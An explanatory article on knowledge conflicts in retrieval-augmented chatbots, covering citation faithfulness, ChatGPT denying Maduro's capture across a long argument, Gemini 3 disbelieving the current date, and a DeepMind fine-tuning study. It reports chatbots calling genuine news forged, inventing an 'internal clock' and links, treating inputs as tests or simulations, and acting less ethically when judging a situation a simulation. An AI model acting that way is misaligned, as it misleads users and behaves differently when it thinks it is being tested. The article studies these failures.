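# Refutation loops in retrieval-augmented language models, and what source provenance can do about them

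## How a model answers from documents, and what it means to agree with them

A large language model is a program that continues text. The facts in its answers come either from its input, which can range from a short question to many documents, or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The knowledge stored in the weights is called *parametric knowledge*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. Lewis and Perez (2020) presented this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* to address the lack of a good way to update what a trained model knew or to show where its answers came from. They connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

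Many chatbots now do something similar with the live web. But a fetched document sometimes contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model may then rebut the document instead of revising its answer. If the user supplies a better document, the model may rebut that one too. A *refutation loop* is a run of such turns, in which the model gives a new reason to reject each new contradicting source. The phrase is not an established technical term, and most of the relevant research appears under the term "knowledge conflict".

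### From question to cited answer

The pipeline starts with a decision whether to search, which the model itself makes in the big commercial products. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude models search when a request depends on current or changing information, and answer directly when it draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts, mathematics or coding concepts. Google describes the same step for its Gemini models. This is somewhat circular, because the model judges whether a fact is stable using its weights, which may be out of date. The step can fail outright, as when ChatGPT denied the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it had happened, a case the Columbia Journalism Review discussed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

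If the model does search, it writes the query itself. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, some models can also open a page and search within it.

A search engine, or a smaller retrieval program, then ranks the candidates. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical research setup. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used BM25, a formula that scores shared words, to pick 30 for each question. A second, neural ranker reordered the 30, and the model received the top five. Both rankers score how well a passage fits the question, not whether it is true.

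The surviving passages go into the input as text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) joined the top five passages and put the question after them. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result enters the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. In newer versions, before answering, Claude writes and runs code that filters out some of the results.

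Then the model generates its answer. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the whole process as one conditional probability:

P(y | x, E, M, T, θ)

Here y is the answer, x the user's prompt, E the external documents, M the model, T its training data and θ its trained weights. Without retrieval, E is empty and everything else stays the same.

Citations come last, and systems add them in different ways. Some write the full answer and then look for supporting pages. Others have the model write citation markers along with its sentences, while the passages are still in the input. The two methods look much the same to the user. Google's citations link a stretch of the answer, marked by its start and end positions, to a web address, and Anthropic's include up to 150 characters of the cited text.

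### Why the passage does not automatically win

The expression that Pang and colleagues give conditions on both the documents, E, and the weights, θ, without ranking E above θ.

A developer can ask for such a ranking. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to answer only from the numbered passages and to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short. But that instruction is also part of x, and it only makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Training that rewards the use of documents also changes these probabilities, by changing θ. Neither method guarantees that the model will discard its stored answer when a passage disagrees with it.

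Whether a model answers from memory or from the supplied text can depend on details that ought not to matter. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across 47,299 such prompts, the models returned the memorized capital about 30% of the time on average, the larger models more often than the smaller ones. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence to finish, "Of course, the capital of…", changed that rate by about 95 percentage points, although the planted falsehood stayed the same. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the one-line falsehood, all 31 models leaned further towards the planted answer. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the choice between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. Their largest model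 has 32 billion parameters and some of the others date from the GPT-2 era, so the rates probably do not carry over to the strongest current systems. The lack of a rule for choosing between memory and context does carry over, because it follows from the design.

A strict rule would not be desirable, because a model that always deferred to its input would repeat any forgery that a search fetched. *Task Matters* (2025) recounts early studies that reported models relying on their own knowledge when the prompt contradicted it. But Xie (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models could be highly receptive to contrary evidence if it was coherent and convincing. When the input held evidence on both sides, however, the models showed a strong bias towards whatever agreed with their memory. This makes correcting a model difficult, because adding more documents to the input may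 also add one that matches the old answer.

### Documents against memory, documents against documents

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world title, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with a 2025 cutoff has stored in its weights that Argentina are the champions, and any report of the 2026 final contradicts this.

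Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, call this a context-memory conflict. They attribute it mainly to changes in the world since training or to misinformation in the document. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a later survey, also lists updated information as a prevalent cause. RAG is a standard remedy for outdated knowledge, but Xu and colleagues point out that it is bound to run into such conflicts because retrieving a document doesn't change the model's weights.

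The model may be unable to tell the two causes apart, because a true report of the 2026 final and a forged one contradict the same stored fact in the same way. It should revise its answer if the report is true and object if it is forged. A refutation loop is therefore not necessarily an error, since a model that rejects five forged documents in a row, with a good reason each time, has responded correctly.

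Retrieved documents also disagree with each other, which Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict. Models are not especially good at detecting it. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted contradictions in sets of documents and asked four models whether any were present. With plain instructions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right about 90% of the time when it reported a contradiction, but it caught only about 30% of the sets that contained one. The task is hard for people too. Expert annotators were shown 40 sets in which a third document made two others incompatible, and they spotted the conflict in 17. Claude 3 Sonnet is old now, but *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) still reports shortfalls in seven models, over six types of conflict that include misinformation and differences in time. It also reports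 a consistent bias towards evidence that comes earlier in the input. If so, the order in which a ranker places two passages can change the answer.

A refutation loop tends to begin as a conflict between a document and the model's memory. Once the model has written its first rebuttal, that rebuttal becomes part of the input, so the next document contradicts both the model's weights and its own earlier text. Fouilhé and colleagues recorded one answer to one prompt, and results like these apply more directly to the first turn of a loop than to later turns.

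### Consistent, supported, faithfully cited

Suppose a user asks who is the mayor of Eastmere, an invented town, and the search returns two short documents.

- Document 1, a notice from the town council, 5 May 2026: "Ana Ruiz took the oath today for a second term as mayor of Eastmere."
- Document 2, an item from a local news site, 14 June 2026: "The mayor of Eastmere opened the new library on Saturday."

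One model answers that the mayor is Paul Dent and cites document 2, a news item that names nobody. This answer is *consistent*, meaning that it contradicts nothing in the document it cites. It is also wrong if the council is right about who the mayor is. Consistency is a weak requirement because an answer can meet it by not citing the document that contradicts it.

A claim is *supported* when the cited document states or implies it. For example, "The mayor is Ana Ruiz", with a citation to document 1, is supported. The idea goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which formally defines it as "Attributable to Identified Sources". A sentence s is attributable to a passage P, which the system supplies along with s, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with some chosen level of confidence, reading s as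 of a time t.

Under the definition, the hearer may reason from what a passage states. One example passage from Rashkin and colleagues gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but it supports the sentence that he was 25 when the album came out. Support also depends on the time t, especially for claims about who is mayor. The council's notice supports "Ana Ruiz is the mayor" in the summer of 2026 but would hardly support it in 2040.

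Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from the definition and leave the quality of the source to other measures. An answer that cites the council's notice is therefore still supported even if somebody forged the notice.

Now suppose the model's training data covered Ruiz's first term. The model would have written her name without any documents, and it cited document 1 because it matched the answer. The answer is true and the document supports it, but the citation wrongly implies that the answer came from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation *faithful* only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. By that standard, a system that looks for supporting pages only after writing the answer cannot produce faithful citations.

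A different model, whose training data ended while Dent was still in office, could produce the same sentence about Ruiz with the same citation. In that case the name came from document 1, so the citation is faithful. The two answers look identical, and telling them apart requires changing the input, for instance by replacing the name in document 1 and asking again. Khan and Bhuyan planted decoy text instead, and judged roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Both models give the right name while Ruiz holds office. When she loses an election, the model that wrote from its weights may keep naming her, and users who trusted its citations will have had no warning.

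### What provenance can record

*Provenance* is the record of where a document came from, who made it and when, and how it reached the model. The town council published the Eastmere notice, and it is in a position to know. The notice is dated 5 May 2026. If that is after the model's training cutoff, a conflict between the notice and the model's weights is a reason to doubt the weights.

Provenance can also include the chain of copying. If three news sites reprint the council's notice, a search returns four pages that rest on one source, and without the chain they look like four independent confirmations. Another part of provenance is the *channel*, or how the document arrived: the user pasted it, the model's own search fetched it, or a developer supplied it. The channel matters because it is easier to type an official-looking notice into a chat window than to put one on the council's own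 website.

Current systems pass along only some of this. A result from Anthropic's search tool has a web address, a title, the content and a "page age", which is when the site was last updated. The address hints at the publisher, but the page age can be much later than the date of the fact on the page, and no field shows whether the page copied its content from elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Search results* documentation, developers can supply their own documents either as tool output or inside a user's message, and Claude cites whatever source and title they provide. The label is therefore only as reliable as the person who wrote it, and the same document with the same label can arrive by two channels.

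Singh and colleagues note that facts stored in a model's weights are expensive to update and their provenance is difficult to trace. When the council's notice contradicts a stored fact about Paul Dent, only the notice has a publisher and a date. The model's knowledge cutoff gives just a rough latest date at which the stored fact could have entered the training data.

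## ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that a Justice Department plane carrying him landed at an air base in New York State the same day. He pleaded not guilty to drug trafficking charges, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. For a language model trained before that day, the news contradicted the many statements in its training data that Maduro was president.

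### Four chatbots on the morning of the raid

A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, put the same question to the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to Perplexity, a search service built on language models. He asked, in effect, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. His question presupposed that this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* excerpts his account.

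ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or sanctions and criminal charges that sounded like military action. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, heard about the results from Barrett, who wanted his comment. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus writes that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

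Chatbots had missed big news before. Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* describes the hour after President Biden withdrew from the 2024 election, when almost all the popular chatbots either said he was still running or declined to answer. In 2026, ChatGPT and Perplexity also explained why the user believed otherwise. Such an explanation can be reused to dismiss later evidence. For example, ChatGPT blamed headlines, so it can dismiss a headline the user offers in reply for the same reason.

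### An old cutoff or a missing search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it tested had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University, rejected this explanation on 27 January in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Its staff had given ChatGPT Wired's prompt on Monday, 5 January, two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model over the weekend, so its weights were presumably as out of date on Monday as they had been on Saturday. The Tow Center concluded that the failure came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so chatbots don't search for every question. The companies don't disclose how this choice,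 called routing, works. The Tow Center called the failure a product defect because the companies advertise live search as their way of keeping answers current.

ChatGPT's correct answer on the Monday shows that the training cutoff alone cannot explain its wrong answer on the Saturday. It doesn't quite prove that ChatGPT failed to search on the Saturday, since other things could have changed in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, and the problem already seemed to be fixed. He credited a patch by OpenAI, but his only evidence was the better answer. A lack of news coverage seems an unlikely cause, because Claude and Gemini answered correctly at the same hour and could only have done so by searching. Routing is the most plausible explanation, but confirming it would require OpenAI's logs.

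Perplexity's error needs a separate explanation, because the company promises answers drawn from the web in real time. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing on the query, so the answer may have rested on stale data. If the trigger was the strangeness of the claim, the process was circular, because Perplexity checked the news less thoroughly when it sounded false and then relied on that weaker check to declare it false.

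The following month, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News reports over fourteen days and gave them to six chatbots with search switched on. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. On the questions about the United States and Canada, switching search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

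Suzgun and colleagues also had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had found nothing adequate or had found a source with different details. It had overridden retrieved evidence in only 8.2%, although the share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These labels are rough, since all three models agreed on barely more than half of the errors. The questions asked about details such as the host city of a round of peace talks, which seldom contradict anything a model learned well in training. Overriding is probably more common when the news reverses a well-known fact, as Maduro's capture did.

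Making chatbots accept whatever the user's question assumes would be a poor fix. Suzgun and colleagues added small errors to some of their questions, for instance by crediting a figure to the Heritage Foundation when the news report credited it to another organization. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and even the best of the four models in this part of the test accepted it 20% of the time. The two tests differ in many ways, but a system that judges a premise by how plausible it sounds would both reject a sensational truth, as ChatGPT did in January, and accept dull falsehoods, as GPT-5 did in February.

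### The April conversation

Wired's test recorded single answers. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, records a much longer conversation in which ChatGPT still denied Maduro's capture more than three months after it happened.

In That Howling Infinite's *Diligent chatbot unearths fool's gold* records an earlier argument with ChatGPT, about a rumor that Japan's government, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, would bar visitors with Israeli passports. ChatGPT called the rumor almost certainly false and pointed to "telltale errors" in it, including the claim that Takaichi was prime minister. She had been prime minister since October. ChatGPT may well have been right about the rumor, but it used a gap in its own knowledge as evidence of a fake, as it did repeatedly in the argument about Maduro.

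**The bare claim.** The blogger first pointed out that news media of every kind acknowledged Maduro's arrest on 3 January. ChatGPT replied that the arrest was not part of the verifiable record. It argued that an event of that size would fill every front page and set off emergency sessions at the United Nations, and that none of this had occurred. It repeatedly returned to this argument and offered to examine any specific sources.

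The blogger then passed on Claude's criticism that a well-calibrated model should admit uncertainty about recent events. ChatGPT agreed, and wrote that it should have said it was not aware of the event and that a recent claim would need checking. It then repeated that there was no credible evidence of an arrest.

The blogger listed CNN, ABC News, Al Jazeera, NPR, Wikipedia, the Congressional Research Service and others. ChatGPT replied, fairly, that naming outlets didn't verify the claim. It suggested that an AI search tool had assembled a false consensus, or that somebody had vandalized Wikipedia or faked the pages. It asked for the link or text of an actual article.

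The blogger pasted a BBC report of 6 January about Maduro's court appearance and the swearing-in of Rodríguez. ChatGPT called it fabricated or corrupted, saying that the tone was too cinematic and the foreign reactions too thin. It also cited missing spaces in the byline and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in the middle of the text. Copying a web page into a text box often causes such formatting flaws, so ChatGPT treated damage from the copying as evidence of forgery. It now asked for court video, Justice Department statements or UN transcripts.

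The blogger then showed ChatGPT a photograph and a 7 April report from the Associated Press, a news agency, on Rodríguez staying in office past her 90-day limit. ChatGPT called this a much stronger attempt, but added that "the more 'authentic' it looks, the more revealing the seams become". It objected that the report gave a contradictory account of who was legally president, and also that the story was almost too coherent. It pointed out that a genuine AP story would be easy to find on AP's website, but it asked the blogger for a working link instead of looking there.

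The blogger tried an argument instead of a document, asking why Washington had stopped talking about Maduro if he was still in power. ChatGPT replied that the silence was a sign that nothing had happened. The blogger then pointed out that President Trump had mentioned the raid in his State of the Union address. ChatGPT responded that it couldn't verify this and that one mention would not be enough, because Trump would have boasted about such a raid constantly.

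**The State of the Union extract.** The blogger pasted the passage from the address of 24 February. ChatGPT judged it a pastiche of Trump's style, with more military detail than a president would disclose. It then wrote that the BBC text, the AP text, an Al Jazeera screenshot and the speech all agreed, but that "none of them exist independently of the chain in which you encountered them". This may be its best point in the whole conversation, since all four had reached it through one person's messages.

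The blogger then pasted the full transcript of the speech. ChatGPT replied that it contained too many enormous events to be real, such as an agreement by NATO members to spend 5% of GDP on defense and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both happened, in June and September 2025. ChatGPT treated news that was unfamiliar to the model as invented, and the full transcript contained more of it, so it seemed even less believable than the extract. ChatGPT also called the overall story "too clean".

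ChatGPT's reasons changed with each document, but its conclusion stayed the same. It treated untidiness as evidence against the BBC article, and tidiness as evidence against the AP report and the speech. Its earlier rebuttals may have contributed to this, because a model's previous answers can make it more likely to reach the same conclusion again.

Later that day the blogger showed ChatGPT a screenshot of headlines from CBS, the BBC, Axios and an Australian site about an American soldier who had won around $400,000 by betting on the raid. ChatGPT responded that agreement across several outlets suggested a real incident, though it had dismissed that kind of agreement before. It still flagged the headlines as suspicious because they treated the capture as background. When the blogger told it to look into the capture itself, it concluded that Maduro was probably in US custody after some kind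 of US operation and that Washington had recognized Rodríguez. It based this on "the material in this conversation". The recognition of Rodríguez had appeared in the AP report that it had earlier rejected as synthetic.

The acceptance was only partial. ChatGPT maintained that the "clean, cinematic version" of the capture was not settled fact. It also still denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, which he had been since 1 January.

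### How far the record can be trusted

This is one user's account of one conversation, published because it was infuriating. The post does not say which ChatGPT model produced the answers or whether web search was on. ChatGPT repeatedly asked the blogger to look things up, which suggests that it wasn't searching, but it could have had a search tool and not used it. The answers also contain unexplained stray words in Hindi, Arabic and other scripts. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question could change how often a model answered from memory, so a second attempt at the same argument might have ended sooner, or not at all.

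*ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, by Abe Gurko (abewontbesilent), describes a similar dispute over whether Mamdani was mayor. ChatGPT eventually conceded that he was. When Gurko later gave it the article he had written about the dispute, it told him that the article was wrong and that Eric Adams was mayor. Two anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they make a one-off glitch less likely.

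The bigger limit is that the blogger pasted every document, so the conversation cannot show how ChatGPT would have treated the same AP report if its own search had fetched it.

ChatGPT could also have given a better answer without searching, one it had written out itself and then ignored. Anthropic now instructs its models to give roughly that answer. The 16 April version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), from the same month as the conversation, tells Claude to use an available tool before asking the user to look something up, and to admit that it often cannot know about events after its cutoff. By September, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) stated that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. These instructions don't establish how reliably the models follow them.

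### Why ten documents may do no more than two

Although the capture was real, many pictures of it were fake, so ChatGPT had some reason to suspect forgery. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to trace some viral photographs to Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found an image of soldiers escorting Maduro whose creator said he had made it with AI. Forged pictures of an event are a reason to be careful with pasted material, but they do not show that the event was invented.

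A small calculation shows how such caution can turn into a dead end. The numbers below are an illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them inside ChatGPT. Suppose a reader starts with three hypotheses:

- The event is real, with probability 0.001.
- The event did not happen and somebody is fabricating material about it, with probability 0.01.
- Neither is the case, with probability 0.989.

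Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities after a document arrives. The reader multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of receiving such a document if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let the likelihood of a convincing news article be 0.9 if the event is real, and also 0.9 if somebody is fabricating, because a competent forger produces convincing articles. If neither is the case, let it be 0.001. After n documents the probability that the event is real is

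P(real | n documents) = (0.001 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.001 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.989 × 0.001ⁿ)

The last term in the denominator soon shrinks to almost nothing. The factor 0.9ⁿ then cancels, which leaves 0.001 / 0.011, or one eleventh.

| Evidence received | Event is real | Material is fabricated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 pasted document | 8.3% | 82.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 pasted documents | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.01% |
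| 10 pasted documents | 9.1% | 90.9% | about 0% |
| 10 pasted documents and 1 item that is hard to forge | 64.3% | 35.7% | about 0% |
| 10 pasted documents and 2 items that are hard to forge | 97.0% | 3.0% | about 0% |

The first document has a large effect because it nearly rules out the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. After the second, belief in the event stays near 9% however many more arrive, because every document fits a real event and a forgery equally well. This limit depends only on how likely the reader initially thought a real event was compared with a forgery. If both had started with a probability of 0.001, the limit would be 50%.

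*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) had already applied this idea to police line-ups. It starts from even odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was rigged so that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%, and past a certain point, each extra witness who agreed made guilt less likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a related argument about reports of telepathy. Someone who starts out thinking deception likelier than telepathy will take more sensational results as stronger evidence of deception.

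Belief falls in the line-up example because perfect agreement is more typical of a rigged line-up than of an honest one. ChatGPT reasoned similarly when it called the speech "too clean". Suppose, in the illustration, that a polished article has a likelihood of 0.7 if the event is real and 0.9 if somebody is fabricating. Belief in the event then rises to 6.5% after one document but falls to 0.8% after ten, so a user who keeps adding good sources would end up lowering that belief.

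Copying a real article is probably at least a little easier than faking one. If the likelihood of seeing each document were 0.9 given the event and 0.8 given fabrication, each would help slightly, but the event would become more probable than fabrication only with the twentieth, which is more articles than most people would paste to correct a chatbot.

Even with these pessimistic numbers, ChatGPT's answers were not justified. A belief of 9% justifies saying "I can't tell" but not flatly denying that Maduro has been captured. ChatGPT also treated the missing coverage as evidence, as if it had searched and found nothing. But if the model isn't searching, it will see no coverage whether or not the event happened. Seeing none is then equally likely under all three hypotheses and should not change their probabilities.

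### Evidence that a forger could hardly supply

The last two rows of the table add a different kind of evidence, with a likelihood of 0.9 if the event is real and 0.05 if somebody is fabricating it. Each such item multiplies the odds of a real event against a fabricated one by 18. The first raises the odds from 1:10 to 18:10, a probability of about 64%, and the second raises them to 324:10, or 97%. It would take about 25 of the slightly informative articles, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, to match one of these items.

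The AP report could have been an item like that if it had arrived through ChatGPT's own search. A forger would then have had to break into AP's website or deceive the search engine. The words would be the same either way, but the fetched copy would be much better evidence. Two fetched copies count as two items only if a forger would have to fake them separately. A second page from a website that somebody has already broken into adds almost no evidence.

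This also explains why the blogger could not convince ChatGPT by meeting its demands. It asked for a working AP link, an official press release and a UN transcript because they are hard to fake. But a link is only text to a model that cannot open it, and a press release pasted into the chat is as easy to forge as a news article. The blogger kept supplying better documents through the chat, which ChatGPT did not trust, when a single search by ChatGPT could have settled the matter.

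The calculation does not explain why ChatGPT conceded after seeing the headlines about the soldier's bet, which came through the same channel as the rest of the evidence and were no harder to forge. Perhaps a story that mentions the capture only in passing looks less like an attempt to prove it. But ChatGPT did not give that reason, and had treated the passing mention as suspicious. The change may have been due to wording or chance.

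A search would help only if the model trusted what it found, and Google's Gemini 3 has disbelieved its own search results.

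## Gemini 3 and the current date

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had early access to Gemini 3. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released the model, he told it the date. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it kept responding that the year was still 2024. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025," he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

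According to TechCrunch's article, reprinted by BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed Gemini news articles, images and Google search results during the argument. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images. The images were genuine, so Gemini was finding signs of forgery in real material, as ChatGPT did with the BBC report on Maduro.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini looked up the headlines he had already shown it, including those about Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It confirmed that they were true and immediately reversed its position. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, and it apologized for gaslighting him.

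Unlike the Maduro conversation, this one included a search. Gemini did not accept the news when Karpathy supplied it, but did when its own search returned the same news, which fits the earlier calculation about pasted and fetched copies. But this is one conversation, and turning on a tool can also add instructions to the model's input, possibly including the date. Nobody seems to have repeated the conversation while changing only how the news reached the model.

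### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Gemini 3 generates reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a summary of that reasoning. In February 2026, a Gemini 3 Pro user posted several of these summaries from ordinary questions, and they showed the model still treating 2026 as unreal even though search was working.

For example, when asked who leads the Department of War, as the US government now calls the Defense Department, Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning had treated the 2026 dates in its search results, and their mentions of a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president, as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the strongest language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation about the future. When asked about an episode of The Charlie Kirk Show that Vance had hosted from the White House, it concluded that the search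 results were simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled future scenarios. It counted the prompt's statement of the current date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. It then decided to answer as if the results described current reality.

According to the user, the answers were nearly always reasonable, although Gemini took a lot of time and text to reach them. Karpathy's Gemini had told him he was wrong. In February the disbelief was just as elaborate, but little of it reached the user.

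The standards for citations don't capture this difference. Suppose Gemini took Hegseth's name from a news page and cited the page. The answer is consistent with the page and supported by it, and the citation is faithful because the page influenced the answer. Gemini can meet all these standards without treating the page as true, just as a reader can report what happens in a novel without believing it.

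That may be good enough for a simple factual question, but it is less safe when the task calls for judgment. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the writer of a newsletter on recent AI news asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit it. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model, gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini's reasoning treated that date as the future and the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", which gave it no reason to check the facts. It settled on editing for flow, clarity and internal consistency.

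Sometimes the disbelief causes errors that the user can see. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a January 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a user showed a Gemini model a picture of a log with a 2026 date, and the model treated the log as buggy. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* reports that Google's coding agent offered to add references to a website, invented the links, and then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. The date may not be the whole cause, since the coding agent may have other faults and the user suspected a difference in training.

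Google DeepMind's interpretability team has studied how Gemini acts when it describes a situation as artificial in its reasoning. The situations were staged ethical tests, not news. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it called the situation a trap or a safety test, and more often when it called it a puzzle or a simulation. One passage of its reasoning read, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation." These are correlations, and the team doesn't claim that the reasoning caused the actions. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model's disbelief is harmless just because it answers a factual question correctly.

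Earlier Gemini models had the same problem, and it showed more in their answers. In the April 2025 thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user told the model the correct date. The model's reasoning listed four possible explanations: a typo, a sincere mistake, a test, and a wrongly set clock on the user's computer. It did not mention that the model's training data might be a year old. The model then told the user that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024, although a language model has no such clock. Another participant in the thread reported convincing Gemini that he was sending it information from the future, which it apparently accepted more easily than the correct year.

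### Swapping the training examples

These are anecdotes, mostly from people who were annoyed or amused enough to post. In June 2026 the same DeepMind team published a more systematic study, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. It defines *date confusion* as skepticism, stated in Gemini's reasoning or in its answer, that the year is 2026. The team measured it with 800 prompts asking for a summary of a document dated 2026. A language model judged each response, and the score was the percentage that expressed such skepticism.

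The test supplies the document with the request, so it is closer to Karpathy's conversation before he switched on search than to the February questions. The score also counts a doubt about the date equally whether it stays in the reasoning or reaches the user. It therefore measures how often Gemini treats the date as false, and doesn't separately measure how often this gives the user a worse summary.

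The team wanted to know which part of training produced the trait. Developers first *pretrain* a model to continue a huge body of text. In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts, often written by another model, called the teacher. Gemini 3 Flash shows date confusion after its SFT, while Olmo 3, an openly released model, does not. But the two differ in their pretrained models, SFT prompts and responses, so a direct comparison can't separate the causes.

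To separate them, the team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses. One set was Olmo's own training data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

The same pretrained model still showed date confusion when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when trained on Olmo's responses to the same prompts. DeepMind concludes that the SFT responses are largely responsible for the confusion. The results with Kimi and GLM responses support this, so the conclusion doesn't rest on a peculiarity of Olmo's data. In general, the more date confusion a teacher showed, the more its student showed, though students always showed less than their teachers.

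This rules out some simpler explanations. Olmo's responses were enough to remove the trait, so pretraining had not fixed it. The trait also appeared with Olmo's prompts, so Gemini's own SFT prompts were not needed. The results also count against *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. That effect depends on the two models starting from the same initial weights, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

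Next the team mixed the two sets, using Gemini's response for some prompts and Olmo's for the rest. When it chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. The team then chose prompts by content, selecting the 734 of 10,000 (about 7%) for which either model's response mentioned a date. It tried swapping the responses to those prompts, and also tried deleting the prompts.

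| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Present, almost unchanged |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo | Absent, almost unchanged |

Gemini's responses to a small group of prompts are enough to produce the trait (row 3), and replacing those responses is enough to remove it (row 4). Deleting them hardly helps (row 5), even though the other two results suggest that deletion would also remove the trait.

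### Why deletion fails and replacement works

Deleting the 734 prompts from the training data, the natural fix for a bad habit in a model, would have done almost nothing to reduce date confusion, even though they were the right examples to find. DeepMind describes the prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the trait, but "necessary" is a little strong because the trait persists without them.

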